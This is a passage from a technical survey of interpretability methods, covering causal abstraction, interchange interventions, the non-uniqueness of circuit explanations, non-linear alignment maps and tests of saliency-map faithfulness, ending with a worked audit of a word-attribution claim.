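A grouping can be valid for one output and invalid for another. If a network computes y1 = a + b and y2 = a + 2b, the sum S = a + b determines y1 but not y2. The inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both give S = 4, but y2 is 7 for the first and 6 for the second. The same applies to supernodes in attribution graphs, such as the one that Ameisen and colleagues made from three features for "digital". Merging features this way is exact only if they influence all later nodes in the same proportions.

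The order of computation matters too. Xia and Bareinboim exclude any group in which one member influences another through something outside the group. Suppose a researcher merges an attention head in layer 3 with one in layer 7, and an MLP in layer 5 reads from the earlier head and feeds the later one. The merged node would be both a cause and an effect of the MLP, so nobody could run the high-level model step by step.

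A grouping that fails in general can be nearly right over a small range of inputs. The product a·b equals S − 1 + (a − 1)(b − 1), where S = a + b. If a and b both stay between 0.9 and 1.1, the last term is at most 0.01 in size, so S alone predicts the product almost perfectly.

A coarser explanation can fit every ordinary input and still be wrong. Let S = a + b. If b is 2 on every ordinary input, then a·b = 2S − 4 exactly. If we set (a, b) to (1, 3), the formula predicts 4 but the network outputs 3. We can find this mistake only by setting values that ordinary inputs never produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) requires the explanation and the network to agree under interventions on every set of non-input high-level variables, so testing one variable at a time is not enough.

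These conditions apply only when an explanation moves to larger units. Class activation mapping meets them when it combines the channels in each cell, but not when it enlarges the grid, because it then moves from cells to pixels, which are smaller units. Many different pixel patterns give a cell the same value, so the value alone is not enough to identify which pixels were responsible.

### Keeping some parts or grouping them all

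Geiger and colleagues break abstraction down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. Each can produce a faulty high-level model. For example, if X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2, a model that merges both values of X into "true" can't determine whether Y is 2 or 3.

Dropping variables keeps a subset of the parts, while merging variables groups the parts into classes. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares a subset to a chapter of a book and a grouping (a "quotient" in mathematics) to a summary. Someone who has read only the first chapter knows its exact words but nothing about the rest, whereas a reader of the summary knows roughly what happens throughout the book but not its wording.

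The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is a subset explanation because it describes a few heads in detail on one kind of sentence. The claim that early layers of an image network detect edges and curves, and later layers combine these into objects, is a grouping explanation. It covers the whole network but does not predict any output exactly. The analysis of modular addition is both, because the part it explains is nearly everything the network does.

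Subset explanations fail when the omitted parts affect the result, and grouping explanations fail when members of a class behave differently. Xia and Bareinboim's example of a drug trial involves both omission and grouping. Patients can take two doses, and the drug helps only wealthy patients who take both. A simplified model merges the doses into one variable, "took both doses", and drops wealth. Merging the doses is safe because recovery depends only on whether a patient took both. The error comes from dropping wealth, since wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses and make up 94% of those who do. The simplified model matches all the observed frequencies, including a recovery rate of 85% among patients who took both doses. It therefore predicts that 85% would recover if everyone took both, when only 50% would.

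Circuits averaged over examples also combine the two operations. They keep a subset of the heads and treat all examples of a task as one class. The circuit of heads A and C described earlier failed because the two examples did not belong in one class.

*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* argues that the two kinds of explanation work best together. Inspecting individual neurons can test a claim about what early layers do, and a rough map of a network's modules can show which neurons are worth inspecting more closely.

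### Many explanations of one small network

Nobody can test every setting of a large network, so researchers test a sample of *interchange interventions*. These are activation patches that copy the activations thought to represent a variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. They then compare the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap. For y = 2(a + b) + c, with the base (1, 3, 1) and the source (5, 2, 0), copying a and b should give 2·7 + 1 = 15. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

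Even a perfect IIA does not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They looked for circuits that compute XOR after the removal of everything else, then labelled the neurons with logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings.
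- **Algorithm first.** They took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. One was "A or B, but not both", and the other was "A without B, or B without A". Both matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

There are so many labellings partly because a neuron's values can support several labels. If a neuron computes A + B, its values for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It represents "or" if 1 and 2 both count as true, and "and" if only 2 does. A later layer may rule out one of these labels, but often it does not.

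Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

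Not all of these explanations conflict. The circuit test deletes the rest of the network and checks only the answers, so a circuit that passes is sufficient to produce them. If a network computes the same answer along two paths, both paths are sufficient. The explanations conflict when someone presents one path as *the* way the network computes XOR.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well. They point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If the goal is a sense of understanding, researchers may want a single explanation and will need stricter criteria. One option is to require that an explanation account for every low-level state, as causal abstraction does but the usual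 IIA test does not. Choosing the smallest circuit would not be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but want anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

### Alignment maps

A high-level variable need not match a separate group of neurons. Suppose a network stores two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Neither coordinate matches an input, but after rotating the axes back, a researcher can change one stored input at a time. Geiger and colleagues extended causal abstraction to such cases. An *alignment map* is the function that translates activations into the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search, the method from the previous section, uses only linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones.

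That freedom can make the test meaningless. Suppose a network copies x, a whole number from 0 to 3, to its output. Someone claims that it first computes two binary digits, u (1 if x is at least 2) and v (1 if x is odd), and then outputs 2u + v. A lookup table can convert the stored x into (u, v) and back. If we copy v from the source input 3 into the base input 0, the digits become (0, 1), the table converts them back into 1, and the network outputs 1, as it should if the claim were true. Every other swap works too, even though only the lookup table computes the digits. A linear map could not do this, because rescaling a single number does not separate it into two digits.

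Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. With unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task can reach perfect IIA on any network that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
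- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

The maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the claimed algorithm first determines the order of the names. The team trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models whose weights were still random, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had nearly perfect IIA from the start.

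The choice of map also affects where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests the relevant variables are easiest to find early on. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

A harder test can expose some of these false matches. The map for the name task failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so it had evidently learned about particular names rather than a general correspondence. Linear maps followed the models' own accuracy more closely, but they sometimes exceeded it, so they may also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that a network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to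 do so.

### Roles and fillers

Adding up concept vectors is a simple linear way to represent a sentence, but it loses the order of the words. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that networks instead combine two kinds of vector, a *filler* for each element and a *role* for its position. The representation is

W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the filler vector f_i by every entry of the role vector r_i. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. For a small example, let "cats" be 1 and "dogs" be 2, with (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 1). Adding the fillers alone gives 3 for both.

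To test the proposal, the researchers fitted this formula to a network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. Small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters gave entirely correct answers at least 97% of the time, on average, in every combination of task and design. The roles in these tests recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list. Giving all letters the same role worked badly, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically. Causal abstraction would predict this exception, because the original order doesn't affect the sorted list and a network can therefore treat all orders as one class.

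The paper reports similar structure in seven large language models. In one intervention, changing the role of "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" made the model behave as if the lawyer were clever. A formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked on sentences in which it was. If each pair of word and role, such as "scientist as subject", were instead a separate concept, the sentences used for fitting would have contained no examples from which to learn that one.

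If the proposal is right, an importance score for "cats" leaves out the word's role, which is half of the unit, and a dictionary of single directions would need an entry for every combination of word and role. The evidence is better for the general form than for any particular set of roles. Roles that record a word's distance from both ends of the sequence can imitate roles that record it from one end, so a good fit does not show which the network uses.

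### Is there a true unit?

One position is that every network has a correct set of units, which better methods will eventually find. A trained network is fixed and performs definite operations, much as Olah's compiled program had variables before anyone tried to recover them. Some theorems also guarantee a unique answer under certain assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in an unknown number of concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

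These theorems show that unique units are possible, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the data that researchers have to check for each model. The latents of ordinary SAEs change with the random seed and dictionary size, which is evidence that current methods have not found such units.

Another position is that the unit should depend on the purpose. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) survey the internal parts, or *mediators*, that studies of language models use to explain how inputs lead to outputs. They judge each kind by whether it involves little of the network (sparsity), works on many inputs (generality), affects only the behaviour in question (selectivity) and stays true to the original model (faithfulness). No kind does best on all four. A whole layer, for instance, is perfectly faithful, because replacing all its activations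 with those from another input gives exactly that input's output, but it reveals little about how the network works.

| Goal | Suggested unit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis | Learned directions, such as SAE latents | They may not match the network's own computation, and someone has to interpret them |
| Test a hypothesis about the mechanism | Subspaces found by methods such as distributed alignment search | They require a hypothesis and matched inputs, and the method may learn the concept itself |
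| Locate or edit a behaviour | Neurons, attention heads or whole layers | They often respond to many unrelated things |

Some of this advice is open to dispute. Mueller and colleagues prefer learned directions to neurons for explaining behaviour, partly because an earlier study got smaller circuits with SAE latents. Arora and colleagues have since found neuron circuits that are just as sparse. The survey also treats locating and editing as one goal, although it cites Hase and colleagues' finding that the best place to edit a fact is not always where tracing locates it.

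The purpose of an explanation determines which question to ask, but not whether the answer is correct. Whatever the purpose, S does not determine the output of a network that computes a·b, except over a range where the approximation is good enough.

Joshi and colleagues want each claim to name its *estimand* (the exact quantity it is about), the interventions it covers, and its *equivalence class* (the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart). For example, a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request shows only that the activations contain that information. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, researchers can claim this effect for the prompts they tested, but they can't yet claim to have found "the refusal mechanism".

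For the network y = 2(a + b), with S = a + b, the estimand could be the change in y when S goes from 4 to 6, and the interventions could be all settings of a and b with those sums. The equivalence class then includes 10S, because a high-level model with the variable 10S and the rule y = (10S)/5 passes the same tests. It excludes a − b, which is −2 for both (a, b) = (1, 3) and (a, b) = (2, 4), although y is 8 in the first case and 12 in the second.

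On this view, an explanation is unique when the evidence determines the answer, and "what entities exist" is a separate question. Which explanations researchers can distinguish also depends on what they can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A new intervention can likewise distinguish explanations that were equivalent under earlier evidence. This approach makes claims easier to compare and check, but it doesn't establish which quantity is worth estimating.

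Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same when conditions change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the components that implemented it changed. A description of the algorithm's steps would then still be correct for the next version of the model, whereas a list of attention heads might not be.

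## Tests for spurious localization

Nobody can check every possible change to a large network, so researchers test for particular errors. A map can pass one test and fail another, because each test detects a different error.

| Possible error | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The map depends on the input but not on what the network learned | Randomize the weights | Whether the map marks the right places |
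| The method selects the wrong parts even in a simple network | Plant a known mechanism | Whether the method works on larger networks with many tasks |
| Separate scores hide a joint effect | Compare the whole with its parts | Whether the split among the parts is right |
| The map's outline comes from a grid or segmentation | Move the boundaries | Whether the network used what lies inside the outline |
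| The named unit did not affect the output | Remove or insert exactly that unit | Whether the result holds for other replacements |

### Randomizing the weights

Some importance maps look convincing because they trace the edges in the photograph, but an edge detector, which uses no trained network, can produce a very similar picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each step. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the normal network. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot explain what the network learned.

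Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The result for integrated gradients was ambiguous. A bird in the photograph remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The input remains visible because the method multiplies by pixel values, so the black background of a handwritten digit gets a score of zero whatever the weights are.

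Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passes, but the experiment with the blind area showed that it also highlights parts of an image that a network cannot use.

Later work also cast doubt on the test as a way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise gets close to the best possible score. A common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

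(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical maps then give 1, while two unrelated maps of random noise give about 0.005. Since the test rewards low similarity, a method that outputs noise beats any method whose maps have something in common before and after randomization.

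Faithful maps made before and after randomizing a network's upper layers should often have something in common. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ contains the intact lower layers and g the upper layers being randomized. If φ does not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot depend on that patch whatever g is, so the lake should get little importance in both maps. In networks with skip connections, randomizing one layer may not even change the output much. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's class scores before and after such a change were still clearly correlated. In a test that covered image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, whereas the randomization test had ranked them in the opposite order.

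Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those for a random network. The similarity measure can also change the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after randomizing the last three layers of a VGG16, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but a structural similarity of only 0.45–0.56.

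The test works best for detecting failures. If a map barely changes although the network's output has changed completely, something is wrong, but a larger change does not make one method better than another. Comparing trained sparse autoencoders with partly random ones serves a similar purpose for learned features.

### Planting a known mechanism

Randomization provides no correct map for comparison, but researchers can get a correct answer by building the mechanism into the network themselves. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants a cue word in the training texts of one class. Researchers first verify that the trained model relies on the cue, then check whether an attribution method ranks the cue near the top. They need the first step because a model could ignore the cue and classify the texts by their other words.

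Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, can be used to test circuit-finding methods. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known from the program. But most weights and activations in these transformers are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, so a method could do well or badly on them for reasons that do not apply to ordinary networks.

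In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs. During training, they applied the interchange interventions described in the previous section to both the network and the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. This penalty alone does not keep other parts of the network out of the computation. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds up three nodes with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first belongs to the intended circuit. Swapping its value always gives the right answer because the other two cancel. *Strict* interchange intervention training also swaps the values of nodes outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. Swapping the second node's value alone would break the cancellation, so training removes this arrangement.

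Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the collection's 86 small transformers. ACDC, which tests edges by patching them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but the version that uses integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC.

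Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst case, in the sense that a method that fails on such simple networks will not work on large language models. Gradient methods may be an exception. The planted networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because training continued until every swap gave the right answer, so a gradient method could fail on them and still work on an ordinary network.

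The planted circuits are also correct only for some kinds of intervention. Nodes outside them have no effect when researchers replace their values with averages, but some do when researchers set them to zero. Strict training allows this because, if a node always adds 3 to the output, swapping its value between runs changes nothing. Setting it to zero removes the 3. Such a node carries no information about the input, so it belongs in the circuit only if a circuit has to include constants.

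Later projects have extended the collection. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the roles of 163 components in 84 planted circuits, so researchers can test how a method describes a component as well as whether it selects it. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the edges of planted circuits. Its median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. The network may have partly learned how the benchmark constructs its circuits, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted cases. They know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

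Success on planted circuits is evidence about how a method performs on small networks that each do one task. Most planted-circuit benchmarks use whole heads and MLPs as units, so success is also weak evidence that the method can find subspaces or learned features.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

As the first section showed, the effects of single parts need not add up to their joint effect. For two parts, the difference is the interaction

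I = L(both) − L(first) − L(second) + L(neither),

where L is the output measure after the changes in brackets.

Tan and colleagues derive an approximation for two edges that lead to the same component. If they change the component's input by small vectors Δ1 and Δ2, then

I ≈ Δ1ᵀ Q Δ2,

where Q contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that input. Suppose the output is u1·u2, the product of the input's two coordinates. If one edge adds 0.1 to u1 and the other adds 0.1 to u2, the interaction is 0.01. If both add 0.1 to u1, it is zero. The same component can therefore allow separate scores for one pair of edges and not for another.

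Three parts can have a joint effect even when every pair has an interaction of zero. For example, if the output is u1·u2·u3 and all three values start at 0, changing any one or two of them to 1 leaves the output at 0, but changing all three raises it to 1. Researchers cannot test every group in a large circuit, because even 30 parts have more than a billion subsets. They can at least compare the sum of the single effects with the effect of changing the whole set at once.

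Attribution scores can add up to the correct total and still divide it wrongly, as with the relevance propagation rules discussed earlier. Methods such as integrated gradients match the total by design, so checking the total can expose numerical errors but cannot show that the individual scores are correct. For a learned subspace, the corresponding check compares the subspace's effect with that of the full vector.

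### Moving the boundaries

The outline of a heatmap may come from the units that the method used. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of three image transformers. The blocks' edges matched those of the cells in the 7×7 grid, each of which the software had enlarged to 32×32 pixels. Only one of the transformers, Swin, computes attention within shifting windows, but all three have the same blocks, so the windows alone can't explain them.

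To check a single map, a researcher can shift the photograph by half a cell (16 pixels here) and recompute the map. If the outline belongs to the object, it should also move 16 pixels. An outline that stays put or jumps by a full cell comes from the grid. A shift of exactly 32 pixels would miss this error, because the object and the grid values would move together. The shift can also change what the network computes, so the researcher should confirm that the class score stayed about the same before comparing the maps.

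Testing methods that use *superpixels*, irregular groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, requires a different segmentation instead of a shift. LIME removes random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its ear, but one superpixel contains both the ear and a piece of wall. LIME will give the whole superpixel a high score. If a second segmentation separates the two and only the ear keeps its high score, the wall's apparent importance came from the first segmentation.

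The equivalent for text is to give the model the same word split differently, as "super" and "b" instead of "sup" and "erb". The scores of the pieces will change, but the whole word's score should stay similar if the model still processes it as the same word. An unusual split may prevent this, so a change in the whole word's score is evidence against the method only if the model's answer stays the same.

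A map can pass all these checks and still mark something the network did not use. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) calls the general property *transformation consistency*. Transforming an image and then computing its map should give the same result as computing the map and then transforming it. A method that always highlighted the brightest object would satisfy this condition for any shift, whatever the network did.

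Stability under small changes to the image has the same weakness, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, attention rollout was by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat. Measures of how concentrated a map is can also mislead, because a method that works with large superpixels or a 7×7 grid can score better than one that works with pixels just because its units are coarser.

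### Overlap with the object

Many studies judge a map by whether it falls on the object in the picture. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the outline used for the object. It applied 13 attribution methods to eight vision models, where possible, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The first measure, the *pointing game*, counts how often the brightest pixel lies inside a rectangular box around the object. The second adds up the map's values inside the object's exact outline and divides them by the total for the whole image. Grad-CAM got these scores:

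| Model | Brightest pixel in the box | Share of the map on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

A random pixel lands in the box 61% of the time because the boxes cover more than half of the average image. Attention rollout, which applies to only one of the eight models, ViT-B/16, scored 0.64, barely above chance. On three models, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel was always in the box, but only 51–60% of the map's total lay on the object, about three times as much as for a random map. Some of the total probably falls outside the object because a 7×7 grid is too coarse to follow the outline of a dog.

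Using the exact outlines also changed the ranking of the methods. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies when the image contains noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. With the box measure, the ranking of methods on one model only weakly predicted the ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.35, so a method that did well on a convolutional network needs a new test on a transformer.

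Even with better outlines, overlap tests faithfulness only when the task guarantees that the background is uninformative, as in the dataset of pasted shapes. Otherwise the network may use the background, as with the cross on the x-rays in the first section. A faithful map then gets a low score, while a map that wrongly marks the object gets a high one.

Akter and colleagues studied a medical case where this matters, the classification of brain tumours into three types from MRI scans. Earlier work had shown that parts of these scans outside the tumour also reveal its type. For example, scans of different tumour types tend to show different slices of the head. They compared ordinary training with a method that also rewards transformation consistency in Grad-CAM maps. The table gives averages over five divisions of the patients into training and test groups.

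| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest pixel in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three tests that changed the image did not consistently show that the maps had become more faithful. The differences in those tests were no larger than the variation between patient groups, so they do not show that faithfulness stayed the same either. Akter and colleagues conclude only that better overlap is not evidence of better faithfulness. The comparison is harder to interpret because consistency training changes the network as well as its maps. Overlap would rise whether the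 network had started to use the tumour more or the map had merely moved onto it.

For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but less than 6% of the map lay in the tumour. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may recognise these scans by other anatomy. Telling these two explanations apart requires changing the scans.

### Removing or inserting the named unit

The most direct way to test a claim about one part of an input, such as a dog's ear in a picture, is to replace that part and leave the rest unchanged. Common benchmarks use the deletion and insertion tests from earlier sections, which remove pixels from an image or add them to an empty one in order of importance. These tests evaluate the whole ranking of pixels, so a good score does not confirm a claim about any particular region.

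Deletion tests also introduce their own units, because the researcher has to choose the size and shape of the piece to remove and what to put in its place. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using fill-ins such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill-in.

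They proved that the same thing happens in a linear model. For f = x1 + 3·x2 at x1 = 10 and x2 = 1, setting x1 to zero changes the output by 10, and setting x2 to zero changes it by 3, so x1 matters more. But adding noise to x2 changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to x1, so x2 matters more under that test. Gradient times input is optimal for the first test, and the plain gradient is optimal for the second. Both tests are valid, but they rank the inputs differently because each measures importance relative to a different kind of change.

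Rankings from the insertion test were more stable, but the reason is worrying. The test starts with an image that contains only the fill-in, and 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so a method can do well by quickly restoring the picture to something the network can recognise. With most fill-ins, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained nothing else. Picard and colleagues found that no existing fill-in both removed the evidence and kept the image natural. Their own fill-in, designed separately for each network, was a better compromise.

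The shape of a removed piece can contain evidence. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight simple fill-in colours with LIME on a photograph of a band-aid, and none made the band-aid the most important superpixel. A fill-in close to the original colour changes little, and the network may still recognise the object if its outline remains visible. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) found that superpixels chosen for their importance did worse than random regions when removed, but not when inserted alone, probably because removal leaves the object's outline in place.

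The result of a removal test also depends on the network and the size of the pieces removed. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out patches in random order quickly changed a ResNet's answers, so it was hard to tell a good explanation from a random one. A vision transformer was less affected, but random superpixels disturbed it more than random 16×16 patches, probably because the superpixels were larger on average. A removal test therefore needs a control that removes regions of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the image.

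Retraining is one way to deal with unnatural images. Researchers remove the supposedly important pixels from the training images too, then train a new network on them. This makes the altered images familiar, but the new network may learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. The test then measures whether the removed pixels contained information missing from the remaining ones, not whether the original network used them. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared twelve combinations of retraining, removal order and fill-in. The rankings of attribution methods agreed better when the fill-in estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added a little noise than when it used a fixed colour.

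Tests of attribution methods for language models can also be skewed by how much text they remove. Suppose two methods rank three words in the same order, one with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A test that removes words in proportion to their scores will remove much more of the text for the first method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for how much information the test is expected to remove for each method.

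Some test settings produce almost no signal. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly by changing random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and correlating the change in output with the sum of the attribution scores in each set. They used the software's default set size but only 20 sets per image instead of the default 100. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied about as much (0.22–0.25). The averages for each method and model ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and the order of the methods changed so much between models that a statistical test could not distinguish them (p = 0.57). The methods may still differ in faithfulness, because a few scattered pixels may be too small a unit to affect these networks.

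Researchers can try several plausible replacements and report how much the result varies. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates methods with two kinds of perturbation because the choice can change the scores. Agreement between replacements is good evidence that the named unit matters. However, if removing a unit has no effect, the network may still have used it, because another part may supply the same information.

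### An audit of one claim

Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "Slow service, great food" a score of −1, and an explanation gives the word "service" a score of −3, shown in dark red. Someone concludes that the model used the word "service" as evidence against the restaurant.

The audit starts by naming the two units. The unit of explanation is the word "service", and the unit of computation is the vector at the second position in a middle layer, because the method obtained its score by replacing that vector with a neutral one. The method measures the vector's effect, then attributes that effect to the word that entered at the same position. That attribution is correct only if the part of the vector that affected the output came from that word.

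If the step is correct, replacing "service" in the text with a similar word should change the score about as much as replacing the vector did. If it is wrong, replacing "service" should have little effect, and replacing some other word should account for the −3.

A toy network illustrates the test. Its attention copies each adjective's value to the noun after it, and the network adds up the values at the nouns. "Slow" has a value of −3, "great" has 2, and all other words have 0.

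| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Replace the vector at "service" with a neutral one | 2 |
| Replace the word "service" with "delivery" | −1 |
| Replace the word "slow" with "usual" | 2 |
| Replace "slow" with "usual", but restore the original vector at "service" | −1 |

The second row confirms that the position matters. In the third row, replacing "service" changes nothing, so the claim about the word is wrong. The fourth row shows that the effect comes from "slow", and the last shows that all of it passes through the position of "service". A correct claim would be that "slow" lowered the score by 3 compared with "usual", and that this information was stored at the position of "service".

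Testing a real model would require more replacements. "Slow delivery" is still a complaint, but "slow cooking" may be praise. If replacing "service" with "cooking" raises the score but replacing it with "delivery" doesn't change it, the model is responding to the combination, and the researcher should make the claim about the phrase "slow service". The researcher would also have to replace both words together to measure any interaction, and replace all the pieces of a word if the tokenizer splits it. Deleting "service" would be a poorer test, because "slow" would then describe the food in "Slow, great food".

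Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which covers most of what another researcher would need to repeat this audit:

| Checklist item | Entry for the audit |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The sentiment model's score for this review |
| Features, grouping and display | Words, with position scores shown as word scores and signs kept |
| Reference | "Delivery" and "usual" in the text, a neutral vector inside the network |
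| Meaning of absence | Replacement with a word of the same kind, not deletion |
| Path or sampling method | None, because each test makes the replacement directly |
| Axioms | The separate effects need not add up to the total |
| Approximation and randomness | The number of replacement words and the spread of the results |
| Sanity check | The map recomputed with random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | The effect of each replacement, repeated on reworded reviews |
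| Known failure modes | Words that act together, backup sources and unnatural replacements |

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It has no separate entry for the internal quantity that a method scored. For claims based on hidden layers, the report should also state which vector the method replaced, in which layer, and why the vector's effect should count as the effect of a word.
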